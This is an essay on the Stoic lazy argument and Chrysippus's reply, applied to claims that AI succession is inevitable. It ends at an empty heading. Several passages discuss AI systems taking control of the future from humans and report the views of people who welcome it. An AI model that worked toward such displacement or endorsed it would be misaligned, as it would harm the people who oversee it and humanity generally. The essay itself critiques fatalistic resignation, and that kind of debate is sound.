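# The Stoic Lazy Argument and Fatalism about AI Succession

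## Fate, determinism and the claim that AI will succeed humanity

The lazy argument, also called the idle argument, is an ancient argument that acting to affect an outcome is pointless because the outcome is fated either to happen or not to happen. The Stoics, a school of Greek philosophers, had to answer it because they held that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, replied that many outcomes are fated together with the actions that bring them about. Some people now say that AI systems will take control of the future from humans and that nobody can prevent this, and some of them conclude, as in the lazy argument, that trying is pointless.

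Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on what "nobody can prevent this" means. The Stoics and their critics debated a very similar question for centuries, using simpler examples with much lower stakes.

### The Stoics and their doctrine of fate

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE. Its name comes from the painted porch (*stoa*) where its first members lectured. Chrysippus led the school from about 230 to 206 BCE and was its foremost theorist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* entry. Ancient reports credit him with more than 705 books. No complete treatise survives, but about 475 fragments remain, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* article.

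Chrysippus's two books *On Fate* are lost, and modern readers know them through later authors, most of whom disagreed with him. The Roman statesman Cicero set out the lazy argument and Chrysippus's reply in *De Fato* (On Fate, 44 BCE). Origen, a Christian theologian of the third century CE, preserved another version. The bishop Eusebius, who was collecting arguments against pagan oracles, copied long extracts from Diogenianus, a critic of Chrysippus's books, into his *Praeparatio Evangelica* (Preparation for the Gospel, early fourth century). The exact wording in those extracts is therefore not fully reliable. The substance looks safer, because Cicero and Diogenianus both rejected the doctrine yet report the same reply, and even share an example (a man fated to have children still has to sleep with a woman).

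The Stoics used "fate" to mean the unbroken chain of causes by which everything happens. Human choices are links in this chain like any other event. The Stoics identified the chain with the rational will of Zeus, whom they took to be physically present throughout the world. Fate in their sense covers every event, from a stone rolling downhill to the fall of a city, whereas the doom in a Greek tragedy fixes one terrible event and leaves the rest of life open.

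Cicero reports that Chrysippus used logic to argue that everything happens by fate. Every proposition is either true or false, including propositions about the future. If some motion had no cause, a proposition predicting it would be neither true nor false, because nothing would exist to make it one or the other. So every motion has a cause, everything happens through earlier causes, and everything therefore happens by fate. This argument worried Epicurus, the founder of a rival school, so much that he preferred to deny that every proposition is true or false.

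The weak step is probably the inference from a prediction being true to causes already making its outcome inevitable. Cicero answered that "Cato will come into the Senate" can be true in advance although the causes that bring Cato there are matters of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* entry gives a modern example. Someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National was already right then, though nobody supposes that anything at the time made the win inevitable. Likewise, a forecast that AI will succeed humanity could turn out true without the outcome ever having been unavoidable.

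Chrysippus did not think that fated things were necessary. He insisted, against the logician Diodorus Cronus, that a jewel can be broken even if nobody will ever break it. Cicero doubted that Chrysippus could consistently hold this view while also believing in fate and prophecy.

Critics had two easily confused complaints about the Stoic doctrine of fate. The first was that fate makes effort pointless. Aristotle had remarked, before there were any Stoics, that if everything happened of necessity there would be no need to deliberate or take trouble. Cicero thought that anyone who obeyed the lazy argument would do nothing at all in life. The second complaint was that fate undermines responsibility. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BCE, argued that if earlier causes settle everything then nothing is in our power, and Diogenianus added that praise, blame and exhortation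 would lose their purpose.

Chrysippus answered the complaint about responsibility by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. Similarly, an outside impression prompts a person, but that person's character determines the response. Philosophers still argue over whether this is enough to justify praise and blame. The dispute about AI mostly concerns the other complaint, that fate makes action pointless. Answering it doesn't require a theory of free will, since even a patient without free will could recover because a doctor came.

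### Determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the thesis that earlier conditions, together with the laws of nature, determine everything that happens (*Arguments for Incompatibilism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). The Stoics were determinists. Fatalism here means the view that an outcome will come about whatever people do.

Suppose a woman catches the 8:15 train. If determinism is true, earlier causes had settled long before that morning that she would catch it. But those causes led to that result partly through her own actions, such as setting an alarm, skipping breakfast and walking fast. If she hadn't hurried, she would have missed the train. Fatalism about the train is the much stranger view that she would have caught it even if she had stayed in bed. People slide from determinism to fatalism when they reason that her hurrying made no difference because it was already settled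 that she would catch the train. This doesn't follow, because her hurrying was part of what settled it.

The word "fatalism" has other uses. In everyday speech it often means resignation. Philosophers usually mean the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, and they argue for it from logic or from God's foreknowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they no longer use the name for arguments from causal determinism. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, distinguishes several meanings, including the one used here, that human choice and action have no influence on future events. He finds this view barely coherent and suspects that it merely expresses resigned acceptance.

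Fatalism about everything looks hopeless, since opening an umbrella plainly affects whether one gets wet, but fatalism about one particular outcome is coherent and sometimes true. No human choice will move the next solar eclipse, for example. Diogenianus, in the extracts that Eusebius preserved, wanted to reserve the word "fate" for cases of this kind. Every human being will die, "whatsoever may be done to prevent his dying at all", but he did not count a result as fated if it depended on somebody's diligence. So a fair part of his quarrel with Chrysippus is about a word. Both men agreed that some results depend on human effort, and Chrysippus called these fated as well because he thought the effort had causes too. Diogenianus's remaining complaint is about responsibility, since he also held that a man would deserve no praise for his diligence if outside causes produced it.

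The claim that AI will succeed humanity whatever people do is fatalism about one outcome. It is therefore coherent, but arguing that everything has a cause is not enough to establish it. Establishing it requires evidence that this particular outcome does not depend on what people do.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls AI succession inevitable may mean that it is certain to happen, that it is bound to happen eventually, or that it is bound to happen whatever anyone does. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for a person deciding whether to act.

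Certainty about an outcome is a matter of how probable it is, and influence is the difference an action makes to that probability. In a well-run city, the rubbish will almost certainly be gone by Monday evening because the crews will turn up. Suppose the chance is 99 per cent if they work and 2 per cent if they strike. Their influence is then 97 percentage points, close to the maximum possible. A confident forecast can therefore depend entirely on what people are expected to do. The crews would be wrong to treat the 99 per cent as a reason to stay home, because that figure applies only if they work.

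The claim that AI succession is "bound to happen eventually" leaves the date open. An old boiler will fail some day, but maintenance affects when. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a transition to AI control has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year when it has not yet happened. The chance that it has happened within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after a century and approaches 100 per cent after that. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is already over 99 per cent after a century. The transition happens eventually in both cases, but the average wait is 100 years in the first and 20 in the second, and many people would live their whole lives in the 80 years between.

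The claim also depends on the yearly chance of the transition not shrinking too fast. If that chance began at 1 per cent and halved every year because institutions or safeguards kept improving, the chance of the transition ever happening would stay below 2 per cent, even though it could happen in any given year.

Saying that something will happen whatever anyone does means that no available action affects whether it happens. The eclipse is an example, and this is the only one of the three claims that is fatalist as it stands. It still leaves two things to specify, the first of which is the date. In explaining Aristotle's puzzle about whether tomorrow's sea battle is already necessary, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes "necessary" at a given date to mean that nothing can prevent the battle at that date. An event that is not necessary in this sense now can become so later. One person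 with a bucket can put out a fire at noon that no number of fire crews could stop by evening, so "nobody can stop AI succession" might be false of 2026 and true of some later year.

The other question is who counts as "anyone". No single driver can prevent the evening traffic jam, though the drivers together could. People who call AI inevitable often make a similar point, that no one engineer, company or country could halt development by stopping alone. That may well be true, but it does not show that they could not halt it together. Getting them to act together may still be so hard that the practical difference is small.

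### Who says that AI will succeed humanity

AI succession here means the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans go extinct. People might live on in comfort while AI systems made every important decision, or they might die out.

The definition is unclear about cases where humans merge with machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the current label hides this. Some influential people in Silicon Valley want autonomous AIs to displace humanity, Torres writes, but others hope to become posthuman themselves by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the merging group. Some of these people say that ordinary humans would live alongside their successors. Torres thinks this would not last, because the new beings would have no use for people who consumed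 resources they wanted. This is also a claim of inevitability, though it says only that biological humans will disappear if posthumans come to rule. It depends on the assumption that the successors would not care about keeping people around, which advocates of coexistence deny.

People who expect AI to succeed humanity differ widely in how they feel about it, and some welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's "mind children", "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also compared AIs to children who grow up and go their own way. Daniel Faggella, who writes about creating a "worthy successor", thinks that apes like us continuing for ever would be a poor ending. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, say the future of AI is already written. Kulveit (2025) collects most of these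 statements in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* and considers the ideology behind them false and dangerous.

Others dread succession and still think it likely. They find it hard to see why humans would stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, or why the future would reflect human values by default if humans lost control. Kulveit says most people working on AI capabilities already know this argument. Someone who accepts it may work to prevent succession or may give up. Those who give up share the enthusiasts' forecast but disagree with them about nearly everything else.

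The claim that AI will succeed humanity and the claim that this would be good are separate, and each needs its own support. An earthquake can be both certain and terrible. Still, people tend to hold the two claims together. Kulveit's explanation is that people who build a technology they know to be dangerous are under strain, and a story in which the replacement of humanity is both destined and glorious relieves it. A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the reason a belief is comfortable has no bearing on whether it is true, and the case for inevitability needs an answer on its merits.

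The pseudonymous Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the pro-technology movement effective accelerationism, maintains that the laws of thermodynamics favour futures in which matter captures ever more energy, yet he also calls on people to help speed this process up. If nothing people did made any difference, helping would be as pointless as resisting. Anyone who asks for help must therefore think that human effort has some influence, at least over the timing.

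People take the forecast seriously partly because of what AI can do. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies that develop it, so it already does much of the work of building its successors. Meanwhile, the methods for keeping such systems to human intentions remain unreliable.

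None of this settles whether people should give up. Someone convinced that AI succession is inevitable still has to ask when inevitability makes effort pointless, and the answer may differ from one effort to another. A person might have no influence over whether control passes to AI but a good deal over when it passes, or over what kind of AI receives it.

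## The sick man and the doctor: the lazy argument and Chrysippus's reply

Cicero, in *On Fate*, sets out the lazy argument through the case of a sick man who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
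3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Origen, in *Against Celsus*, gives the same argument in Greek, so nearly word for word that he and Cicero probably drew on a common source. Origen used it to answer the pagan critic Celsus, who had argued that if Jesus was a god and foretold his disciples' treachery, the treachery had to happen, which made Jesus guilty of corrupting his own friends. Origen replied that foreseeing an event does not cause it, and that Celsus was in effect treating a well-known sophism as sound reasoning. People who had never read a philosopher used the argument too. In *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, Soto (2024) quotes Eusebius's complaint that one could hear them ask why they should take any trouble over something that would happen anyway if it was fated.

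### The form of the argument

The argument is a dilemma. It reaches the same conclusion from each of the only two possibilities, so the sick man apparently doesn't need to know which one is fated. This is probably most of its appeal, since he has no way of finding out.

Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?*, points out that the phrase "whether or not you call a doctor" means something different in each premise. In premise 1, where the man recovers, it means that he would have recovered even without the doctor, so calling one is not necessary for his recovery. In premise 2, where he does not recover, it means that he would not have recovered even with the doctor, so calling one is not sufficient. In either case the call is useless, because it makes a difference only if he would recover with the doctor and would not recover without one.

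Read this way, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the fault must lie in one of them. To find it, we can list every way a man's survival could depend on a doctor. The examples simplify real illnesses.

| If he calls a doctor | If he does not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Recovers | A common cold |
| Recovers | Dies | Bacterial meningitis that a doctor can treat in time |
| Dies | Dies | Rabies, once the symptoms have begun |
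| Dies | Recovers | A mild fever, where the doctor bleeds his patients too freely |

According to premise 1, everyone who is fated to recover is like the man with a cold. According to premise 2, everyone who is fated to die is like the man with rabies. But if a man with meningitis calls a doctor and recovers, then on the Stoic view he was fated to recover, yet he would have died without the doctor, so premise 1 is false of him. If he stays in bed and dies, he was fated to die, yet a doctor would have saved him, so premise 2 is false of him.

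The Stoics could not deny premise 3, since they held that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had also rejected Epicurus's solution, which was to deny that every proposition is true or false, so he needed to find the mistake in the first two premises.

Cicero noticed that the argument also works without the word "fate". If "You will recover" has been true from all eternity, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if it has been false from all eternity, you will not recover whether or not you call one. This version doesn't depend on causes or gods, so it is a problem for anyone who thinks that predictions are already true or false, including people who don't believe in determinism. According to Soto, Susanne Bobzien, a leading historian of Stoic determinism, thinks the lazy argument probably began in debates about logic, as a longer version of a puzzle called the Mower. If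 so, its makers were not originally thinking of the Stoic chain of causes.

This version also makes the mistake easiest to see. Suppose it is true today that the man will recover. Then it is trivially true that he will either call a doctor or not call one, and recover. This is compatible with his recovering only thanks to the doctor, so it does not follow that he *would* recover if he didn't call. A true prediction of what will happen doesn't settle what would have happened if he had acted differently. "You will recover whether or not you call a doctor" can express either the trivial claim or the much stronger one, and the argument fails without the stronger one.

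People don't make this mistake about the past. A man who recovered last spring can be certain that he did, and that certainty gives him no reason to think his doctor was useless.

### Outcomes fated together with actions

Origen's answer began with a parody. If it is fated that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If it is fated that you will not, you won't have them whether or not you sleep with one. One or the other is fated, so sleeping with a woman is pointless. Soto cites Bobzien's remark that the Stoics often refuted an argument by building another of the same form with an obviously absurd conclusion. The parody is effective, but it shows only that the lazy argument fails, whereas Chrysippus explained why it fails.

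Chrysippus, as Cicero reports him, divided outcomes into simple and complex. A simple outcome is fixed whatever the person does, and his example was the day of Socrates' death. Complex outcomes are co-fated, or fated together with something else. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we cannot add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because it is also fated that he will sleep with his wife. Similarly, if the wrestler Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus applied this to the sick man, and said that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering.

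Soto takes an exact definition of co-fatedness from the scholar Ricardo Salles. A future event F is co-fated with a present event P if and only if it is predetermined that F will happen *and* that F will happen because of P. So if a man's recovery is co-fated with his calling a doctor, it is fated that he will recover because he calls one. Premise 1 then fails because it treats the recovery as fixed but its cause as optional. Premise 2 fails in the same way when a man's death is co-fated with his neglecting to call. Both premises remain true of simple outcomes, so whether the argument works depends on which kind of outcome is involved.

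Chrysippus's examples connect events in different ways. Wrestling by definition involves an opponent, so one can see that Milo needs one without knowing anything about causes. The tie between Laius's marriage and his son is partly like this, and as far as anyone in antiquity knew, it held without exception. But many sick people recover without a doctor. According to *Bivalencia, fatalismo e inacción en Crisipo*, a study of Chrysippus's fatalism, the link between co-fated events is analytic, so one can find out which present events are co-fated with a future one just by analysing the concepts that describe the future one. This account fits the wrestling example, but analysing the concept of recovery does not show that a doctor is needed.

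Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, notices the same mismatch and concludes that Chrysippus must have meant something wider, that an outcome is co-fated with whatever causal factors it needs in the particular case. This seems the better reading, if only because the reply would otherwise not apply to the example it was meant to answer. Someone who prefers the analytic reading could say that the outcome is really "recovery by medicine", and Origen said almost exactly this when he argued that if recovery is to come through the healing art, the physician must be summoned. That is true, but the sick man can't learn from the meaning of the words whether *his* recovery is to come through the healing art.

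More of Chrysippus's examples survive in the extracts from Diogenianus that Eusebius copied. If a cloak is fated not to be lost, its owner is also fated to look after it. If a man is fated to escape the enemy, he is also fated to run away. In the best example, someone predicts that a boxer called Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd to advise him to fight with his hands down because he is fated not to be hit, since the prediction was based on his exceptional guard.

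The prediction about Milo implies an opponent, whereas the prediction about Hegesarchus is based on his guard as evidence. If he lowers his hands, the prediction could still come true, since his opponent might trip and knock himself out, but the forecaster would no longer have the same reason to make it. Confident forecasts about human affairs often depend in this way on what people are expected to do, so anyone who treats one as grounds for relaxing ought to check first whether the forecaster was counting on them not to relax.

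Ferreira thinks that Chrysippus used the cloak and the boxer against a different objection, one about praise and blame. One can praise a boxer for keeping his guard up, but hardly for having an opponent. In Ferreira's reconstruction, which he admits is conjectural, the objection starts from the premise that people deserve praise or blame only for outcomes that depend on them. An outcome depends on a person only if it happens when he acts and does not happen when he doesn't. Under determinism no outcome meets this condition, so nobody deserves praise or blame. The claim that no outcome depends on a person under determinism is also the conclusion of the lazy argument, so a single reply would answer both. Bobzien holds instead that Cicero and Diogenianus report one reply to one objection. Ferreira has a fair point about the boxer, though the reply works in the same way on either account.

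### Necessity and the rolling stone

Carneades, the head of the Academy, disapproved of the lazy argument. Cicero's wording is slightly ambiguous, but Carneades seems to have thought the argument carelessly put, and he preferred to argue without what Cicero calls trickery. He reasoned that if everything happens through earlier causes, all events form one closely woven web. In that case, necessity brings everything about, and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate.

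This objection to Chrysippus's reply has some force. Chrysippus had pointed out that the call to the doctor is fated as well as the recovery. Carneades could answer that there were now two necessary events instead of one, which would not help if the problem was necessity itself.

But the argument gives a sick man no reason not to call the doctor. One of its premises is that something *is* in our power, so if it succeeds, he should give up the belief in fate and call. If it fails, and everything really is necessary, then his recovery is necessary by way of the call. It doesn't follow in either case that he would have recovered without calling.

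Chrysippus answered the question of necessity separately, by distinguishing "perfect and principal" causes from those that are only "auxiliary and proximate". Cicero reports that when Chrysippus said everything happens by fate through antecedent causes, he meant auxiliary causes. He illustrated this with a stone cylinder, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its shape. A cone given the same push turns in a circle.

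On the Stoic account, human action has the same structure. An object makes an impression on the mind, the mind assents or withholds assent, and assent leads to an impulse and then to the action. Hildebrandt's example is a chocolate cake on a buffet. Seeing the cake corresponds to the push. Whether a person takes a slice depends on whether they like chocolate, what they believe about their health and how disciplined they are. The impression is necessary for the action but does not produce it alone, because two people can see the same cake and only one may eat it.

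Two men have the same fever, and a friend gives both of them the lazy argument. One is convinced and goes back to sleep, and the other sends for a doctor. Since both heard the same argument, the difference must come from the men themselves. Chrysippus would say that each man's choice was therefore up to him, even though it was fated. In his sense, an action is up to someone when it comes from that person's own nature and no outside force compels it, even if the person could not have acted otherwise with the same character in the same situation.

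One objection is that people don't choose their own character. Parents, teachers and illness form it, so outside causes seem to determine what people do after all. Hildebrandt defends Chrysippus by asking how people would react to someone who ate the cake and then blamed his parents for teaching him to love chocolate. Most would reject the excuse, and Chrysippus refused to let wrongdoers blame fate. This is a reasonable defence of how people ordinarily talk, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't persuade philosophers who think an agent must be the ultimate source of an action. Cicero concluded that once both sides had explained their views, they differed only in words.

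Diogenianus objected that what depends on us is the opposite of what is fated, just as sweet is the opposite of bitter. Chrysippus replied that what depends on us is itself included in fate, so Diogenianus posed a dilemma. If guarding the cloak and neglecting it are both in my power, then whether it survives was not settled in advance. But if some external cause produced my wish to guard it, I deserve no credit for saving it. He also argued from the way people speak. Chrysippus says that the cloak is fated to survive *if* you guard it, but nobody attaches an "if" to things that are really fated. People don't say, for example, that everyone will die if such and such happens.

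The argument about "if" is the weaker of these. A conditional can be true even when it is already settled whether its condition will be met. A street lamp with a light sensor comes on if it gets dark, and it will certainly get dark this evening. The "if" means that the lamp's coming on depends on darkness, not that nightfall is in doubt. Ferreira makes much the same point about the warnings in Homer, whom Chrysippus liked to quote. The gods sent Hermes to tell Aegisthus that if he murdered Agamemnon and married his widow, Agamemnon's son would take revenge. The warning was about the connection between the crime and its punishment, and it would be true even if Aegisthus was always going to ignore it.

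The choice Diogenianus offered is much harder to escape. If I deserve no credit for my diligence whenever it had causes, then Chrysippus's position fails, and the rolling stone is his best answer. But the dispute doesn't matter to the man whose cloak is at risk, since both sides agreed that looking after a cloak saves it.

### Alexander on deliberation

Alexander of Aphrodisias, who held the state chair of Aristotelian philosophy in Athens, addressed his own *On Fate* to the emperors Septimius Severus and Caracalla. He wrote it between 197 and 211 CE, according to Magrin (2011). Hildebrandt finds three versions of the lazy argument in it and thinks only one improves on the original.

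One version applies the lazy argument to deliberation instead of action. If earlier causes settle what we do, the argument goes, we would do the same thing without deliberating, so deliberating gains us nothing. The sick man, having learned from Chrysippus that his recovery is co-fated with calling a doctor, might say that if he is fated to call one, he will do so whether or not he makes up his mind to. Chrysippus can reply as before that the call is co-fated with the man's decision to make it. Determinism implies that the man's thinking has causes, but not that he would have acted the same way without thinking.

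A chess program makes this easy to check. Many chess programs are deterministic, so they always choose the same move in a given position when run with the same settings. Yet a program will play far worse if its search is cut from twenty moves ahead to one. The result of the search was predictable, but it would have been different without the search, so the search was not idle.

Alexander also thought deliberation matters because other animals follow their sense impressions, whereas humans can examine an impression and reject it if it proves misleading, and nature would not have given people this power for nothing. A Stoic could agree, since the Stoics thought the purpose of deliberation was to assent to impressions or withhold assent. A modern critic, Tad Brennan, argues that deliberating makes no sense unless the person can actually choose between at least two options. Hildebrandt answers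 on Chrysippus's behalf that the options are open from the deliberator's standpoint, because nothing except her own nature prevents her from taking either. It also seems relevant that she doesn't yet know which one she will take, and that she finds out by deliberating.

In another chapter Alexander predicted that people who believed in fate would give up everything that takes effort and choose easy pleasures, because they would think that whatever must happen will happen anyway. This fails as an objection to determinism for the reasons already given, but it might be right as a prediction about how people behave. Argument can't settle that question, so it needs experiments.

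Hildebrandt's favourite is the last version, which considers the risks of believing in determinism instead of trying to refute it. Suppose we can't tell whether everything happens by fate. Alexander reasoned that if it does and we wrongly believe that it doesn't, we go wrong only in words, because we will still do what we were always going to do. If it doesn't and we wrongly believe that it does, we will neglect many things we ought to have done. So it is safer not to believe in fate.

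Even if Chrysippus's reply is correct, it does not fully remove this danger, because ordinary people might misunderstand it or have reasonable doubts about it. Hildebrandt adds that even a *true* belief in fate could lead someone into idleness, and that person would still have done better without it. But Alexander compared only the harms. A Stoic would say that the belief also has benefits, such as learning to want what actually happens, and that these must be counted too. And if the harm comes from misunderstanding, the remedy might be to keep the doctrine and teach people about co-fated outcomes.

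The comparison changes when the belief concerns a single outcome such as AI succession. As in Alexander's argument, wrongly believing that humans can do nothing to prevent it could mean losing the chance to do so. But wrongly believing that they can prevent it could also do harm, because people might use their limited time trying to prevent succession instead of trying to improve its manner or timing. In Alexander's argument, a mistaken belief in human freedom is an error only in words, because if everything is fated, people control nothing they do.

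### Whether the reply gives anyone a motive

Soto argues that Chrysippus's reply leaves out the lazy argument's real concern, which was whether someone who accepts fate could still feel moved to act. With Chrysippus's answer, a man can explain that he recovered because he went to the doctor. But that explanation works equally well after the event, when there is nothing left to decide, and Soto says it never shows how deliberation and motivation survive if the future is settled. Soto takes this to be a limitation of Stoic determinism itself and not just of one argument.

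This counts against Chrysippus only if his reply had to give the sick man a motive to call the doctor. The man already had one before anyone mentioned fate, since he wanted to get better and thought a doctor might help. The lazy argument was supposed to cancel this motive by showing that the doctor could make no difference. Chrysippus only had to show that the argument fails, which leaves the motive in place. His reply wouldn't persuade a man who didn't care whether he lived, but that man would have no reason to call a doctor even if nothing were fated.

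In one of the extracts that Eusebius preserves, Chrysippus held that many things cannot happen unless we want them and put great effort into them, because they were fated to happen along with our wanting and effort. So desire is part of the chain of causes. Soto is right that this does not explain how a person who has fully absorbed the doctrine keeps on wanting, but the doctrine gives such a person no logical reason to stop.

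Brennan's other objection is more troublesome. Chrysippus tells us that some actions are co-fated with the outcomes we want, but we can't know which ones. If a child has fallen into a pond, the child may drown unless you jump in, but someone else may come to the rescue, or the child may catch hold of a log. The usual advice is to do whatever makes the child's survival most likely. Brennan replies that in a determined world the outcome is already settled and you cannot change how likely it is, so this advice makes no sense and staying on the bank becomes a rational choice.

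Hildebrandt suggests that a Stoic could still recommend the action that usually leads to rescue, but only as a way to act in keeping with one's own desires and character, not to make the rescue likelier. This concedes too much, because the person on the bank wants to get the child out of the water, not to express concern for the child.

A better answer is that an outcome can be settled and still depend on what you do. Suppose children who fall into ponds survive much more often when somebody jumps in after them, because the rescuers pull them out. That causal link holds in a determined world as much as in any other. You don't know what is fated, so it is the best guide you have, and it favours jumping in. Your decision depends on the child's chance of survival if you jump compared with the chance if you don't, and these can differ greatly even though only one of the two actions will ever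 happen. Not knowing whether someone else will arrive in time is a real difficulty, but people who have never heard of determinism face it too.

### Where the reply stops

Chrysippus's reply shows that "the doctor makes no difference" doesn't follow from "it is fated". It works equally well if we replace "fated" with "true", "certain" or "inevitable", as long as the word doesn't also imply anything about what would happen if people acted differently. The reply doesn't depend on the Stoic account of causes or on the rolling stone.

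Chrysippus's reply does not help the sick man find out whether he has a cold, meningitis or rabies. He needs medical knowledge for that, and given the state of Greek medicine he might reasonably have feared the bottom row of the table. A person who tells him that doctors can't cure rabies after the symptoms begin is not using the lazy argument, because the claim rests on evidence that doctors have tried and almost always failed. It may then be true that the doctor cannot save him, and it would be irrelevant that many outcomes are co-fated with human effort.

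Timing can also matter, as with the fire that one person could have put out at noon. Vaccination in the days after a bite usually prevents rabies. Working out when the outcome stops depending on effort requires knowledge of how the disease progresses, which the idea of co-fated outcomes does not provide.

An outcome can also happen through human action without a particular person's action making a difference. Suppose the sick man calls the doctor and recovers because of it, but his brother would have called if he hadn't. On Salles's definition, his recovery is co-fated with his call. But the call fails the test that he would *not* have recovered without it, because his brother's call would have had the same result. People who argue that there is no point in one AI company holding back, because a competitor would go ahead, are describing a situation like this, so pointing out that humans build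 AI does not refute them. They do, however, need evidence about what the competitor would do, just as we would need evidence that the brother would call rather than assume that somebody else already had.

Finally, even where the premises of the lazy argument are true, its conclusion goes beyond them. The premises concern only recovery, but the conclusion is that there is no point in calling a doctor at all. A doctor who cannot cure rabies can still sedate the patient, relieve his pain and protect the people looking after him. Likewise, proof that AI will take control from humans whatever anyone does would show that trying to prevent this is useless. Someone would need a separate argument to show that nobody could affect how soon it happened or what sort of AI took over.

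## The day of Socrates' death: outcomes fixed whatever anyone does

Chrysippus's reply to the lazy argument covers outcomes that depend on what people do, as a recovery may depend on calling a doctor. But he also allowed that some outcomes are "simple", meaning fixed whatever anyone does. In the strange example that Cicero reports, Socrates will die on a given day "whether he does some action or does not do it".

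Socrates could probably have changed the day of his death by acting differently. In 424 BCE he fought in the Athenian defeat at Delium, where he could easily have died 25 years early. In 399 BCE, while he was in prison awaiting execution, he refused his friend Crito's offer to smuggle him out. If the date was fixed whatever he did, then neither recklessness nor caution could have made him die any earlier or later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the example is "quite inapt", because the time of his death depends on what he does.

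This is awkward for Chrysippus because the premises of the lazy argument are true of simple outcomes. Socrates died through a trial, a refusal to escape and a cup of hemlock, much as a patient recovers through a doctor, so one would expect Chrysippus to call Socrates' death co-fated with these events. If even this death was simple, a sick man may wonder whether his own is too, and the lazy argument seems to apply again. Cicero's example is puzzling because it includes the day. "Socrates will die" would have caused no trouble, since he was mortal.

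### Many routes to the same day

Cicero's example probably treats the day of Socrates' death as fixed partly because of a prophecy. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates has a dream in prison and concludes from it that he will die on the third day. Sedley (1993), in *Chrysippus on psychophysical causality*, connects Cicero's example with this dream and takes it literally. In the passage that Ferreira quotes, Sedley says that the causal chain leading to Socrates' death keeps branching into alternatives that never happen. Socrates might have escaped and then been caught, or fallen ill on the run, and he would still have died on the same day, though the route he actually took was fated too.

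Sedley's reading is attractive because Socrates dies whatever he does, and from ordinary causes in every case. Similarly, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, whatever path it takes. The shape of the bowl explains why the marble's paths converge, but nothing comparable in nature would make all of Socrates' possible lives end on the same day. Zeus would have had to arrange it. The Stoics believed in a Zeus who plans everything, so the reading is possible, but it's unclear why Zeus would plan for an escape that he knew Socrates would refuse.

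Bobzien (1998) raises a different objection in *Determinism and Freedom in Stoic Philosophy*. For Sedley, simple outcomes are those that occur in every possible world, that is, however things could have gone. Only the divine mind settles which outcomes these are, and its choices look more or less random to humans. A sick man could then ask why he should call a doctor, when his death may well be one of these outcomes.

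But "it may be simple" is much weaker than "it is simple". Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the outcome of the man's illness is simple, meaning it will be the same whatever he does, and that otherwise a doctor would raise his chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Calling the doctor then raises his chance by 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, which makes the call worth the trouble. It becomes pointless only if he is nearly certain that the outcome is simple.

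A person sometimes has some evidence about whether an outcome is fixed whatever he does. Cicero, discussing the logician Diodorus, contrasts a man with an obviously deadly disease with another who will die of the same disease although the attack doesn't yet look violent. A doctor could recognise the first case. A Stoic might also hope to learn from prophecy, and Ferreira points out that some prophecies in Homer are conditional. Odysseus and his crew may get home if they leave certain cattle unharmed, but if they harm them, the ship and the crew are lost. Socrates' dream has no "if" in it. But the absence of an "if" doesn't reliably show that an outcome is simple, because the forecast that the boxer Hegesarchus would leave the ring unhurt had no "if" either, and that outcome depended entirely on his guard.

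Bobzien's objection is stronger as a point about what Chrysippus is likely to have said. He was answering people who argued for doing nothing, so it would have been odd to tell them that some deaths come on a fixed day whatever anyone does, without explaining how to recognise such a death.

### An altered example

Bobzien therefore suspects that the example isn't Chrysippus's own, and offers two explanations. One is that Chrysippus had no examples of simple outcomes, because everything is fated together with something else, and Cicero made this one up. The other is that Chrysippus wrote "Socrates will die" or "you will die", which follows from being human, and Cicero or his source added the day.

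The first explanation gets some support from Diogenianus, the critic whose extracts Eusebius preserved. He reports Chrysippus as saying that a cloak's survival is not fated "simply", but together with someone's taking care of it. None of the examples he reports is of something fated simply. The second explanation has a parallel in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, which also uses mortality to explain simple outcomes: I will die no matter what I do.

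Ferreira objects that neither proposal fits the dream or Cicero's text as it stands. The text is hard to explain away, because Cicero presents the example as Chrysippus's own words and mentions the day twice, once in the prediction and again in the comment that the day of Socrates' death is fixed. A copyist's stray phrase would not account for both mentions, so if the text is wrong, somebody must have rewritten the passage. Cicero could have done so, since he opposed the doctrine and wrote quickly. But the main evidence for a rewrite is that supposing one makes Chrysippus's view more sensible, and ancient philosophers sometimes chose bad examples.

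### Simple descriptions

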